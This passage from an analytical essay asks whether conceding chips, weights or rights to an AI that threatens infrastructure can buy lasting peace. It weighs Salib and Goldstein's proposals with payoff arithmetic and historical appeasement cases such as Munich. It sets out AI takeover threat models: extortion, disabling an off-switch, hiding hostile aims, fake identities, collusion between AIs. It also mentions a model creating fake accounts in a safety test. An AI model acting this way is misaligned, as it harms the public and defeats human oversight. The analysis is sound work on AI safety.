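Giving AIs a right not to be deleted doesn't reliably change this. People could still make the AI work for them, but would have to treat it better. The AI would need to get more than 1,000 from this arrangement to prefer obeying to fighting, and people would need to get more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the AI alone. Both are possible with 5,000 to share, but not with 3,999. People would also gain by withdrawing the right later, and the AI would know it.

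A contract not to attack wouldn't help either, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. But a court can enforce a contract to swap computing time for a vaccine. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each such trade is worth 3 to each side and that an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have got by attacking.

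In support, they cite research on trade between human groups. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they don't show what happens when one side can replace everything the other produces.

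The arithmetic is also sensitive to discounting, which Salib and Goldstein leave out. They say that including it would generally just mean more trades. But if each trade counted for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the AI would have to expect about 84 trades a year for trading to be worth more than attacking.

Their model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 instead of everything it has earned by trading. A real AI would probably keep the chips it had bought. It would then weigh an attack against future trades only, and the chips might have made an attack more profitable. If they raised the value of an attack from 5,000 to 8,000, the AI would need about 134 trades a year for trading to be worth more than attacking.

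Even when trade is worth more to both sides than fighting, each should trade only if it expects the other to. An AI that expects an attack does better to strike first. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant these rights early, while AIs are still weak. People could exploit a weak AI, so they would show that they meant to cooperate by giving up that advantage and granting it rights. A government that offered the same rights only after a threat to its grid would mainly show that it feared a blackout.

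### Rights after the balance of power has shifted

An AI that can own property can use it to become stronger, and may abandon the arrangement once it no longer fears the courts. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make matters worse if an AI of moderate power used them to grow so strong that it had nothing to fear from conflict and nothing to gain from trade.

They reply that, without rights, such an AI would have attacked anyway, so at worst the rights delay the fight. But delay can leave people worse off. If the AI's chance of winning rises from 30% to 70% during the delay, people's expected payoff is 0.24 from the later fight instead of 0.56 from an early one. The reply is also weaker if conflict wasn't nearly certain without rights, and that near-certainty comes from the payoffs they chose.

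Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI would be forbidden to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve itself without human oversight, and it might have to report how it used its computing power. Courts would base penalties on how much a breach helped the AI gain power, even if the breach had not yet caused harm. AIs would also have no right to self-improvement, unrestricted copying or comprehensive privacy. These limits would rule out much of what an extortionist would demand.

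Other proposals would give away more. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AIs should have inalienable ownership of their weights and of the compute they need to exist. This would give AIs a right to two things an extortionist might demand, and people could never be sure of getting the weights back.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to the worry that giving AIs rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous one. It argues that the law already balances rights against one another and provides for due process, so an AI could have rights and still be subject to an off-switch. This deals with the legal obstacle, but an AI that wanted to keep running might disable the switch rather than challenge its use in court.

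All these schemes rely on someone who can enforce a judgment against the AI. Once nobody can, the AI no longer needs the law to protect its own property, and it can take people's property without legal consequence.

### Who would stop trusting the AI

An AI that breaks its promise to one government may find that nobody else will deal with it. Salib and Goldstein think reputation works well in small communities where the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, but that a large economy of strangers needs formal law.

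Reputation restrains the AI only if the deals it would lose are worth more than what it would gain by breaking its promise. In the worst case considered earlier, that gain is 0.26 of the stake. The lost deals must then be worth more than 0.26 of the stake if others are certain to find out, or more than 0.52 if there is an even chance that they will.

Everyone would notice a second blackout, but people might not notice an AI taking over another data centre, or know which AI had done it. Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts during the UK AISI test, and an extortionist could likewise make its next demand under another name. A government that had given in might prefer to keep that secret. The AI could also claim that the government broke the deal first by trying to disable it, and outsiders might have no way to tell whether this was true.

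An AI that plans to threaten other targets has a good reason to keep its first promise, because the next target will concede only if it believes that conceding ends the threat. The first government would then benefit from a reputation that helps the AI extort others. But the AI needs this reputation only while it needs its targets to give in. If the chips make it strong enough to take what it wants, it no longer needs their trust, so the more a concession shifts power to the AI, the less a government can count on reputation to restrain it.

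Other AIs might still trust the stronger AI if it broke its promise. They could reasonably think that how it treats people who can't punish it is weak evidence of how it would treat an equal.

### Other AIs and unconquered states

An AI or government that the extortionist hasn't attacked may still want to stop it. *Against Coercion* argues that powerful AIs would stay loyal to a legal order because it protected them from one another and kept any one of them from dominating. An AI or neighbouring state that saw the extortionist seize a second data centre might expect to be its next victim.

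Such an ally need not be certain to help. Suppose the chips raise the extortionist's chance of winning to 70%, but an ally helping the government would cut it to 20%. The promise to stop at 0.30 holds as long as the overall chance of winning is no more than 37.5%, so the extortionist must think the ally at least 65% likely to join in. But each possible ally would rather let another do the fighting.

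A possible ally could also join the betrayal. Suppose the extortionist and a rival AI would have a 90% chance of winning together, and the fight would destroy a fifth of the stake. They could then expect 0.72 of the original stake between them. The extortionist already has 0.30, so it could offer the rival up to 0.42. People who had to match that offer would keep only 0.28, half of what they could have expected by refusing to concede.

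The rival has reason to hesitate, because its partner might turn on it after the victory. Humans face the same commitment problem, and the rival's hesitation may protect humans unless the AIs can read each other well enough to solve it.

Other states and AIs also matter because people can move production to them. People protect themselves this way in Thompson's model, but nobody can move farmland or a power station. If so much stayed behind that the AI could still take 3.5 per period instead of 2, it would prefer to skim only if its δ were at least 0.92, up from 0.75.

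Several AIs preying on the same people could be worse than one, since none of them would bear the full loss from ruining their victims. Salib and Goldstein mention a similar historical case, though to make a point about legal protection. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and used the money to find more victims. This damaged the country's trade, but the Inquisition had considerable autonomy and the king could do little to stop it.

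### When the AI can replace human labour

Both Thompson's argument and the case for trade assume that the AI needs something people produce. Salib and Goldstein think this could remain true even if AIs became better than people at every job. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI searching for prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its chips for the search.

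Whether a stronger AI would gain from restraint depends on which resource it is short of. An AI short of chips can gain by hiring people, because they don't need AI chips to live. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy might seize the world's supply and let them starve.

Even an AI short of chips would pay a person no more than it would cost to use a robot instead. Suppose a robot needs ten hours of chip time to do a day's maintenance, and the AI values each hour at $5. Leaving aside the cost of the robot itself, the AI would pay a person up to $50 for the same work. If better software cut the chip time to one hour, the AI would pay at most $5, which might not buy enough food. Salib and Goldstein point out that a more capable AI would have more valuable uses for its chips, which would push wages up. Wages would still fall if the chip time needed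 for the work fell faster than the value of each hour rose.

The lawyer also has to pay her accountant because she can't force him to work. Comparative advantage explains why an AI might want people's labour, but not why it would pay for it. Thompson's model also treats humanity as a single producer, but an AI might want only some people's labour. If it needs a few thousand technicians, it has no encompassing interest in everybody else.

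As robots improve, the protection in Thompson's model weakens and then disappears. In the earlier example, the AI could take 10 at once and then 2 a period, or tax people at 4 a period. If robots on the seized land raised the 2 to 3, the AI would prefer the tax only if its δ were above about 0.86. If they raised it to 4, no amount of patience would make the AI prefer the tax. A very patient AI would then have more reason to seize everything, because it would value the land's future output more. Rival AIs would have no reason to compete for people who produced nothing they wanted, and none would pay in advance for goods it could make more cheaply itself.

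The case for trade could fail even sooner. Salib and Goldstein's result requires that neither side know which trade will be the last. If both knew that robots would replace people in ten years, the AI would gain by attacking at the end, people would gain by attacking just before that, and so on back to the present. Reputation and outside enforcement could last longer, since a rival AI can punish a betrayal without needing human labour, but the rival would need its own reason to protect people.

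AI has gone much further in replacing mental work, as in the Fermat proof, than physical work. Despite recent progress in robotics, it still depends on people to run power stations and build chips. Salib and Goldstein's examples of robots struggling to fold laundry, from 2022 and 2024, are too old to show how long that dependence will last. Thompson cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers put the chance of machines outperforming people at every task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, but most of the recent progress came after the survey. Conceding chips to an AI could also end its dependence sooner, because it could use them to design better robots.

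Salib and Goldstein suggest two ways to preserve the AI's reasons for restraint. Regulators could limit AIs' progress at the jobs people still do best, though people would lose some of the benefits of AI. Governments could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over, which would hurt the AI more than it hurt people. In the worst case, where the AI has a 70% chance of winning, the promise to stop at 0.30 would hold if a fight would destroy at least 57% of what the AI stood to win. The chip system would work even if the AI had no use for human labour, as long as it still needed new chips and couldn't disable the system before it attacked.

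An AI that needed nothing from people would have little reason to rob them, but it might still ruin their land or air while pursuing its own goals. Thompson suggests that people could offer such an AI something in return for limiting the damage, but it is hard to see what that could be if the AI needs nothing from them.

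## What states did when asked to give up sources of strength

Several governments have had to decide whether to give fortified territory to a threatening neighbour, though none has yet had to decide whether to give chips to an AI extortionist. In the most famous case, Britain and France agreed at Munich in September 1938 to let Germany take the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia. Within six months, Hitler broke the promise he had given in return. In a monograph for the US Army, Jeffrey Record judges that Munich has influenced American decisions about using force since the Second World War more than any other event.

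### What Germany gained from Munich

Most people in the Sudetenland spoke German, and Hitler presented his demand for the region as a way to free them. The region also held most of Czechoslovakia's border fortifications, the mountains they stood on, and a good part of its industry. Handing it over would strengthen Germany and leave the rest of Czechoslovakia much easier to attack.

Hitler threatened war unless he got what he wanted by 1 October, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM) in *Neville Chamberlain Meets with Hitler at Berchtesgaden*. In a Berlin speech on 26 September, he also promised "no more territorial problems for Germany in Europe" once the current one was solved (Hitler, 1938, *German Assurance to Czechoslovakia of 26th September 1938*). A newspaper report of the speech, *Final Issue* (Papers Past), says he called it his last territorial demand in Europe.

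Hitler also offered to guarantee what remained of Czechoslovakia, but only after the Czechs had settled with their other minorities "peacefully and without oppression". He could decide whether they had done so, which gave him an excuse to withdraw the guarantee whenever he liked. An AI could do the same by promising to leave the power grid alone as long as nobody "endangered" the AI.

The Czechs were ready to fight. They announced a general mobilisation on 23 September and had more than a million troops under arms within five days, according to *Before It's Too Late*, The Smart Set's interview with the historian P.E. Caquet. The military historian Murray (2014) thinks their position was probably hopeless in the long run but far easier to defend than Poland's a year later. Germany had only three armoured divisions, all with light tanks, and barely enough troops for the campaign.

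The Czechs had no seat at Munich, where Britain and France conceded territory that wasn't theirs. A government could make the same kind of concession to an AI by giving it a private company's chips, or by accepting a deal whose risks fell mainly on another country.

In March 1939 Hitler summoned the Czech president, Emil Hácha, to Berlin and demanded the rest of the Czech lands. Hermann Göring threatened to destroy Prague from the air. Hácha signed before dawn, and German troops occupied the country without a war.

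Murray lists what Germany gained. Captured weapons equipped four of its infantry divisions and all the Waffen SS divisions that invaded France in 1940. Czech tanks equipped three of the ten armoured divisions in that invasion. Germany also got the Skoda arms works, stocks of raw materials, and surplus weapons that it sold to Balkan countries for foreign currency.

Nearly all of this came from the second seizure, in March, not from the Sudetenland itself. The Sudetenland's greatest value to Germany was that taking it made the rest of Czechoslovakia very easy to take. Anyone who had valued the region by its own factories and recruits would have missed most of what Germany stood to gain. A government estimating the value of a block of chips could make the same mistake if it counted only what the AI could do with the chips and ignored what they would help the AI seize next.

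### Separating the transfer from Hitler's aims

There is good evidence that Hitler was lying at Munich, which would be enough to explain why he broke his promise, even though the case looks like a perfect example of a commitment problem.

According to the prosecution's account at the Nuremberg trial, reproduced by the Holocaust History Project, Hitler had told his commanders before the crisis that the question for Germany was where it could make "the greatest possible conquest" at the lowest cost. In spring 1938, a little over a month after annexing Austria, he met General Wilhelm Keitel to discuss conquering Czechoslovakia. Three weeks after Munich, he ordered the armed forces to be ready at any time to smash what was left of the country. The prosecutors chose this evidence to prove a plan for aggressive war, but it is hard to reconcile with his September promise having been sincere.

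So Munich provides little evidence about whether an honest promise would survive a shift in power. It is better evidence that a concession can make a promise easier to break. With the same aims but without the Sudetenland, Hitler would have had to fight a mobilised army behind its fortifications to reach Prague. After Munich he needed only a threat. If he really was looking for the easiest conquests, the concession made the rest of Czechoslovakia a more attractive target.

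Murray adds that Hitler broke his promise partly because Germany was short of resources. Rearmament had exhausted the economy. In an October 1938 report, the Reich Defence Committee warned that a few more days of crisis would have led to catastrophe, and in January 1939 Hitler cut the armed forces' steel by 30% and their aluminium by 47%. Murray thinks these shortages persuaded him to take the rest of Czechoslovakia. An AI that had expanded until it could barely pay for its electricity might be dangerous for the same reason, even if its chance of winning a fight had hardly changed.

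Germany was also gaining strength from sources other than the Munich agreement. It had six armoured divisions by September 1939, and the Soviet Union began sending it supplies after the two countries signed a pact that August. Czech tanks can account for at most three of the seven armoured divisions that Germany added between Munich and the invasion of France. Refusing Hitler's demand would have prevented only part of the shift in power.

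Stalin's demands on his neighbours in 1939 are a slightly cleaner test, because he had a specific defensive purpose. Sechser recounts in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that Stalin feared a German attack on Leningrad through Finland. He asked the Finns for a naval base at Hanko, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a border further from the city. They refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. After more than three months of fighting, which killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, Finland gave up more land than Stalin had originally demanded.

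The countries that conceded to the Soviet Union fared worse than Finland, which refused. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases on their soil in autumn 1939, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer. Finland lost territory but kept its independence. The bases clearly made the Baltic states easier to take over, but here too the stronger side may have planned the takeover from the start, since Stalin and Hitler had secretly agreed in 1939 that all four countries belonged in the Soviet sphere. Finland also had more room to retreat and better ground to defend, so its better outcome wasn't necessarily due to its refusal.

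### Conceding to find out what the other side wants

Even a government that knows about Munich may be right to concede, because it may not know whether it is dealing with another Hitler. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, models a declining state facing a rising one whose aims are unclear. The declining state would rather satisfy limited aims than fight, but if the aims are unlimited, it would rather fight early, before it gets weaker. Standing firm early therefore puts it in a stronger position if war comes, but risks war with a state that concessions would have satisfied. Powell finds that the declining state generally makes a series of concessions.

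The running example shows how this can be sensible. People can expect 0.56 of the stake if they fight the AI now. Suppose they don't know what it wants, but think there is a 40% chance that it would be content with a share of 0.25, a 30% chance that it would be content with 0.30, and a 30% chance that it wants everything and will eventually fight for it. The first concession would raise the AI's chance of winning from 30% to 35%, and the second to 40%.

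If the AI asks for more after getting 0.25, people can rule out that it wanted only that much, and the chance that it wants everything rises to 50%. Fighting at that point would give them 0.52. Conceding again would give them 0.59 on average (0.70 if the AI then stopped and 0.48 if they had to fight), so they should concede. At the start, conceding is worth about 0.65 to them, compared with 0.56 for fighting immediately. They should fight only if the AI makes a third demand.

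Now suppose the second concession would raise the AI's chance of winning to 70%. Fighting after that concession would give people only 0.24, and the average from conceding again would drop to 0.47, below the 0.52 they could get by refusing the second demand. So they should concede once and then stop, even though there would still be a 50% chance that the AI wanted only a little more.

Britain did learn from Munich, but only after Czechoslovakia's army and fortifications were gone. Hitler had said that he didn't want any Czechs, so he couldn't justify taking Prague as uniting Germans. Murray writes that the occupation finally made the British and French see the danger, and Britain guaranteed Poland soon afterwards. A government conceding anything to an AI could at least insist on a similarly clear limit, so that the first breach would be hard to explain away.

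Hitler also revealed his hostile aims quickly, which an AI might not do. According to the dissertation *The Uncertainty of Decline*, existing theories suggest that rising states have strong reasons to hide hostile aims while others can still stop them. If so, their cooperation during that period would be a poor guide to what they will do later. In the dissertation's own models, however, a rising state's cooperation is believable under some conditions, and the declining state has ways to draw out such cooperation.

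How much people learn from an AI's good behaviour depends on how many hostile AIs would behave the same way. If people think there is a 50% chance that an AI has limited aims, and half of the AIs with unlimited aims would make another demand within a year, then a year without one raises that chance to 67%. If every AI with unlimited aims would wait until it was stronger, people learn nothing from the quiet year. Hitler's shortages put him under pressure to act soon. An AI that can store itself with few resources and has no reason to hurry could wait much longer, so Powell's reason for conceding applies best to an AI under some pressure to act.

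### Conceding to buy time

A government that expects another demand may still concede to gain time to prepare for it. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that Britain appeased Germany for this reason. On their account, British leaders understood the Nazi threat and didn't think appeasement would prevent a war. They believed that the balance of power had already shifted towards Germany by 1936 and that British rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade. Other historians dispute this, and Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009), in *Correspondence*, debated it with Ripsman and Levy in the same journal.

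Whether or not Britain meant to buy time, Chamberlain's defenders say the delay let it build the fighter aircraft that saved it in 1940. Murray disagrees for two reasons. First, Britain needed the fighters less in 1938, because German bombers would have had to fly from Germany itself, and the Luftwaffe's own staff thought they could do only minor damage. Second, Britain used the first six months of the delay badly. The government increased the number of fighters on order only by extending a two-year contract to three years, so production didn't speed up, and Chamberlain resisted a larger army budget until late February 1939.

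Murray's case is strongest for those six months. Britain's air defences were much better by 1940, which a defender of the policy could cite, but Germany had also improved, partly with Czech equipment, and a fair comparison has to include both sides. The British Cabinet never made that comparison. Murray reports that Oliver Stanley, a minister, asked what the strategic position would be if Britain handed over Czechoslovakia and then had to fight Germany a year later, but he asked so late that the military chiefs never finished a study and the Cabinet never discussed it.

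A government should ask that question before giving an AI any chips. Suppose the chips would raise the AI's chance of winning from 30% to 50%, and the government wants two years to secure the grid before it fights. It would keep 70% of the stake during those two years. If it discounts the future at 5% a year, the delay is worthwhile only if the AI's chance of winning is about 32% or less by the time they fight. The engineers securing the grid would have to prevent any further growth in the AI's chance of winning and also undo 18 of the 20 percentage points the chips added.

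Two years of peace are worth so little here because a fight settles the division of everything that comes later.

Delay could help people if the AI could only run copies of itself on a fixed number of chips, because the government could meanwhile replace old control systems, prepare to run the grid by hand, and use newer AI models to look for security holes. If the AI could instead use the chips to train better successors, it might improve within weeks, while a utility could need years to replace its equipment. In that case, delay would help the AI, just as Murray thinks it helped Germany.

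### Conceding in one dispute to save strength for another

Powell's model has only one challenger, but Britain in the 1930s also had to worry about Italy and Japan. In *Rational Appeasement* (2004), Treisman argues that a government with several possible enemies and limited resources may have to give in to one to deter the rest.

The usual argument against appeasement is that others will take it as a sign of weakness. Economists modelled this with a chain store that faces possible competitors in many towns. The store may start a price war in the first town, even at a loss, so that competitors elsewhere think it enjoys fighting. Treisman adds a limit on resources. If the first price war uses up the store's money, it encourages competitors to enter the other towns.

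In his model, giving in does not necessarily damage a government's reputation. When fighting would bring heavy losses, even a determined government would avoid it, so observers learn nothing about its determination from its concession. He also finds that a government has more reason to give in to its first challenger if it expects the next one to be more aggressive, because it will need its strength for that later challenge.

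Treisman's main example is Britain's concessions to the United States. In 1895 the United States intervened in a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana. It then threatened to tear up a treaty with Britain and build a canal across Central America, and in 1902 it sent cavalry to the disputed border between Alaska and Canada. Britain gave way each time. It had other worries, including a war in South Africa that eventually tied down 300,000 troops. France didn't conclude that Britain was weak. When British and French forces met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, Britain mobilised its navy and France backed down.

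Spain did the opposite. From 1618 its ministers treated almost every challenge as a test of its reputation, and about fifty years of war followed. The wars helped ruin its finances and provoked rebellions at home. Treisman says the two cases illustrate his argument but don't test it, and Spain had other troubles, such as plague and drought.

A government with one good team of engineers could face the same choice. Suppose it would lose 10 by giving in to an AI in the grid and 6 by fighting it, but fighting would leave nobody to protect the banks. If a second AI then attacked them, the government would lose another 20. Conceding is better if the chance of that second attack is above 20%.

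The argument has three weaknesses when the concession is chips. First, Treisman's model assumes that the government loses something by conceding but the challenger doesn't get better at fighting. The border and canal rights that Britain gave up didn't make the United States much more dangerous to Britain in the next few years, whereas chips could make an AI more dangerous almost immediately. Second, the government may need the chips for its other fights, in which case handing them over wouldn't conserve resources for those fights. Third, the second challenger might be a copy of the first, so a concession to one, meant to free up resources for fighting the other, would strengthen both.

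Even if other AIs didn't infer that the government was timid, they would still learn that threatening a grid works.

Treisman argues that yielding can make sense even if a challenger ultimately wants everything, as long as it asks for only part of it now, because the government may survive longer by conserving its strength. He accepts that giving in is never rational if the challenger would destroy the government in a single step. For a government facing an AI, handing over the model's weights or the last working off-switch might be that step, even if the demand looked small.

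### The Golan Heights

Fearon names the Golan Heights, a plateau overlooking northern Israel, as an example of strategic ground that a state might fight to keep because losing a little of it would greatly weaken the state's position. Israel captured the Heights from Syria in 1967 and held them when Syria tried to retake them in 1973. Later talks about returning them failed. Israel did return the much larger Sinai peninsula to Egypt under their 1979 peace treaty.

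The Golan Heights case only loosely supports the idea that strategic ground is hard to trade. Israel took the Heights during a wider war, so the case doesn't show a state choosing to fight rather than give them up on demand. The 2000 talks with Syria also stalled over a narrow strip of shore beside the Sea of Galilee, where access to water mattered as well as height.

The Sinai had great military value too, yet Israel gave it up. The treaty limited the forces Egypt could station there, and international observers checked that Egypt complied. That suggests a state can give up strategic territory when the new owner accepts limits on its military use and others can verify them. The nearest equivalent for an AI would be chips in a monitored data centre, although it is much harder for observers to tell what a program is for than to count tanks in a desert.

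### How often one successful demand leads to another

We can't tell from Munich how often concessions lead to further demands, because people remember it for having gone so badly. Treisman reports that scholars have found only sketchy evidence that other states see a government as weak after it gives way. He also makes a rough argument that fighting doesn't usually leave aggressors stronger than before, since otherwise one state would rule the world by now. The same reasoning suggests that few concessions set off an endless series of larger demands, or there would be far fewer small countries.

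A more exact figure depends on what counts as a repeated demand. The United States made three demands on Britain in about seven years and got its way each time. That is two repetitions if any new demand by the same country counts, but none if only larger demands over the same issue do. Treisman cites the political scientist Stephen Rock, who found no evidence that Britain's giving way on one issue led to harsher American demands on another. Germany's behaviour after Munich was a repetition under either definition, and a much larger one.

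"Success" also needs a definition. Sechser counts a threat as successful if the target accepts the demand. This definition doesn't cover whether the peace lasted or what the coercer did next. Researchers studying repeated demands would have to follow each case for some years and decide how to classify a state that seized what it wanted without making another demand.

A harder problem is that the demands governments grant aren't a random sample. One reason, in Sechser's model, is that a coercer wants to gain as much as it can without a war, so it asks for less when it expects strong resistance. Threats may therefore succeed more often against determined targets than against weak ones. Powerful coercers ask for more and may fail more often. A record of successful threats will thus contain many modest demands, which are the least likely to change the balance of power.

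Targets add to this bias when they refuse the demands that would weaken them most. Suppose that out of 100 demands, 80 are minor and would barely affect the balance of power, while 20 are major and would shift it sharply. Granting a minor demand leads to another demand 10% of the time, and granting a major one does so 80% of the time. Governments grant all 80 minor demands but only 5 of the major ones. A researcher would then see further demands after 12 of 85 concessions, or 14%. A government that relied on this figure when an AI asked for its own weights would badly underestimate the risk of further demands, which is 80% for a major concession.

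The bias can also run the other way, because historians write much more about concessions that ended in war than about those that quietly settled a dispute. A low overall rate of repeated demands would be good news for a government asked for something harmless. But it would be weak evidence about conceding compute, weights or autonomy unless researchers could find enough cases in which states gave up comparable sources of strength.

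### Where an AI differs from a rival state

Historical cases comparable to giving an AI model weights are hard to find, partly because territory can't be copied. Czechoslovakia lost the Sudetenland when Germany took it and got it back after Germany lost the war. A government that gives weights to an AI still has them, so it loses no strength of its own, but no later victory can restore the earlier situation. In models of bargaining over land, only one side can hold the stake at a time, which describes chips fairly well but weights hardly at all.

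States also turn their gains into military strength slowly, whereas an AI could load copies of itself onto new chips in hours. More than a year passed between the occupation of Prague and the invasion of France, because Germany had to train crews and organise divisions around its captured tanks. This gave Britain and France time to see the danger and respond.

British planners misjudged Germany in 1938, even though a million mobilised soldiers are hard to miss. Murray suspects that the military chiefs were too pessimistic in their assessments because they hoped to get larger budgets. A government estimating an AI's strength would have much less to observe, and would also depend on experts who might have reasons to exaggerate or play down the threat. It could make larger errors than the British did, in either direction.

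Finally, Britain had watched Hitler for five years before Munich. He had sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936 and annexed Austria in March 1938, and Treisman thinks Chamberlain had understood the Nazi threat since 1934. A government facing its first AI extortionist could study only the model's behaviour in invented crises, because there would be no earlier disputes to learn from.
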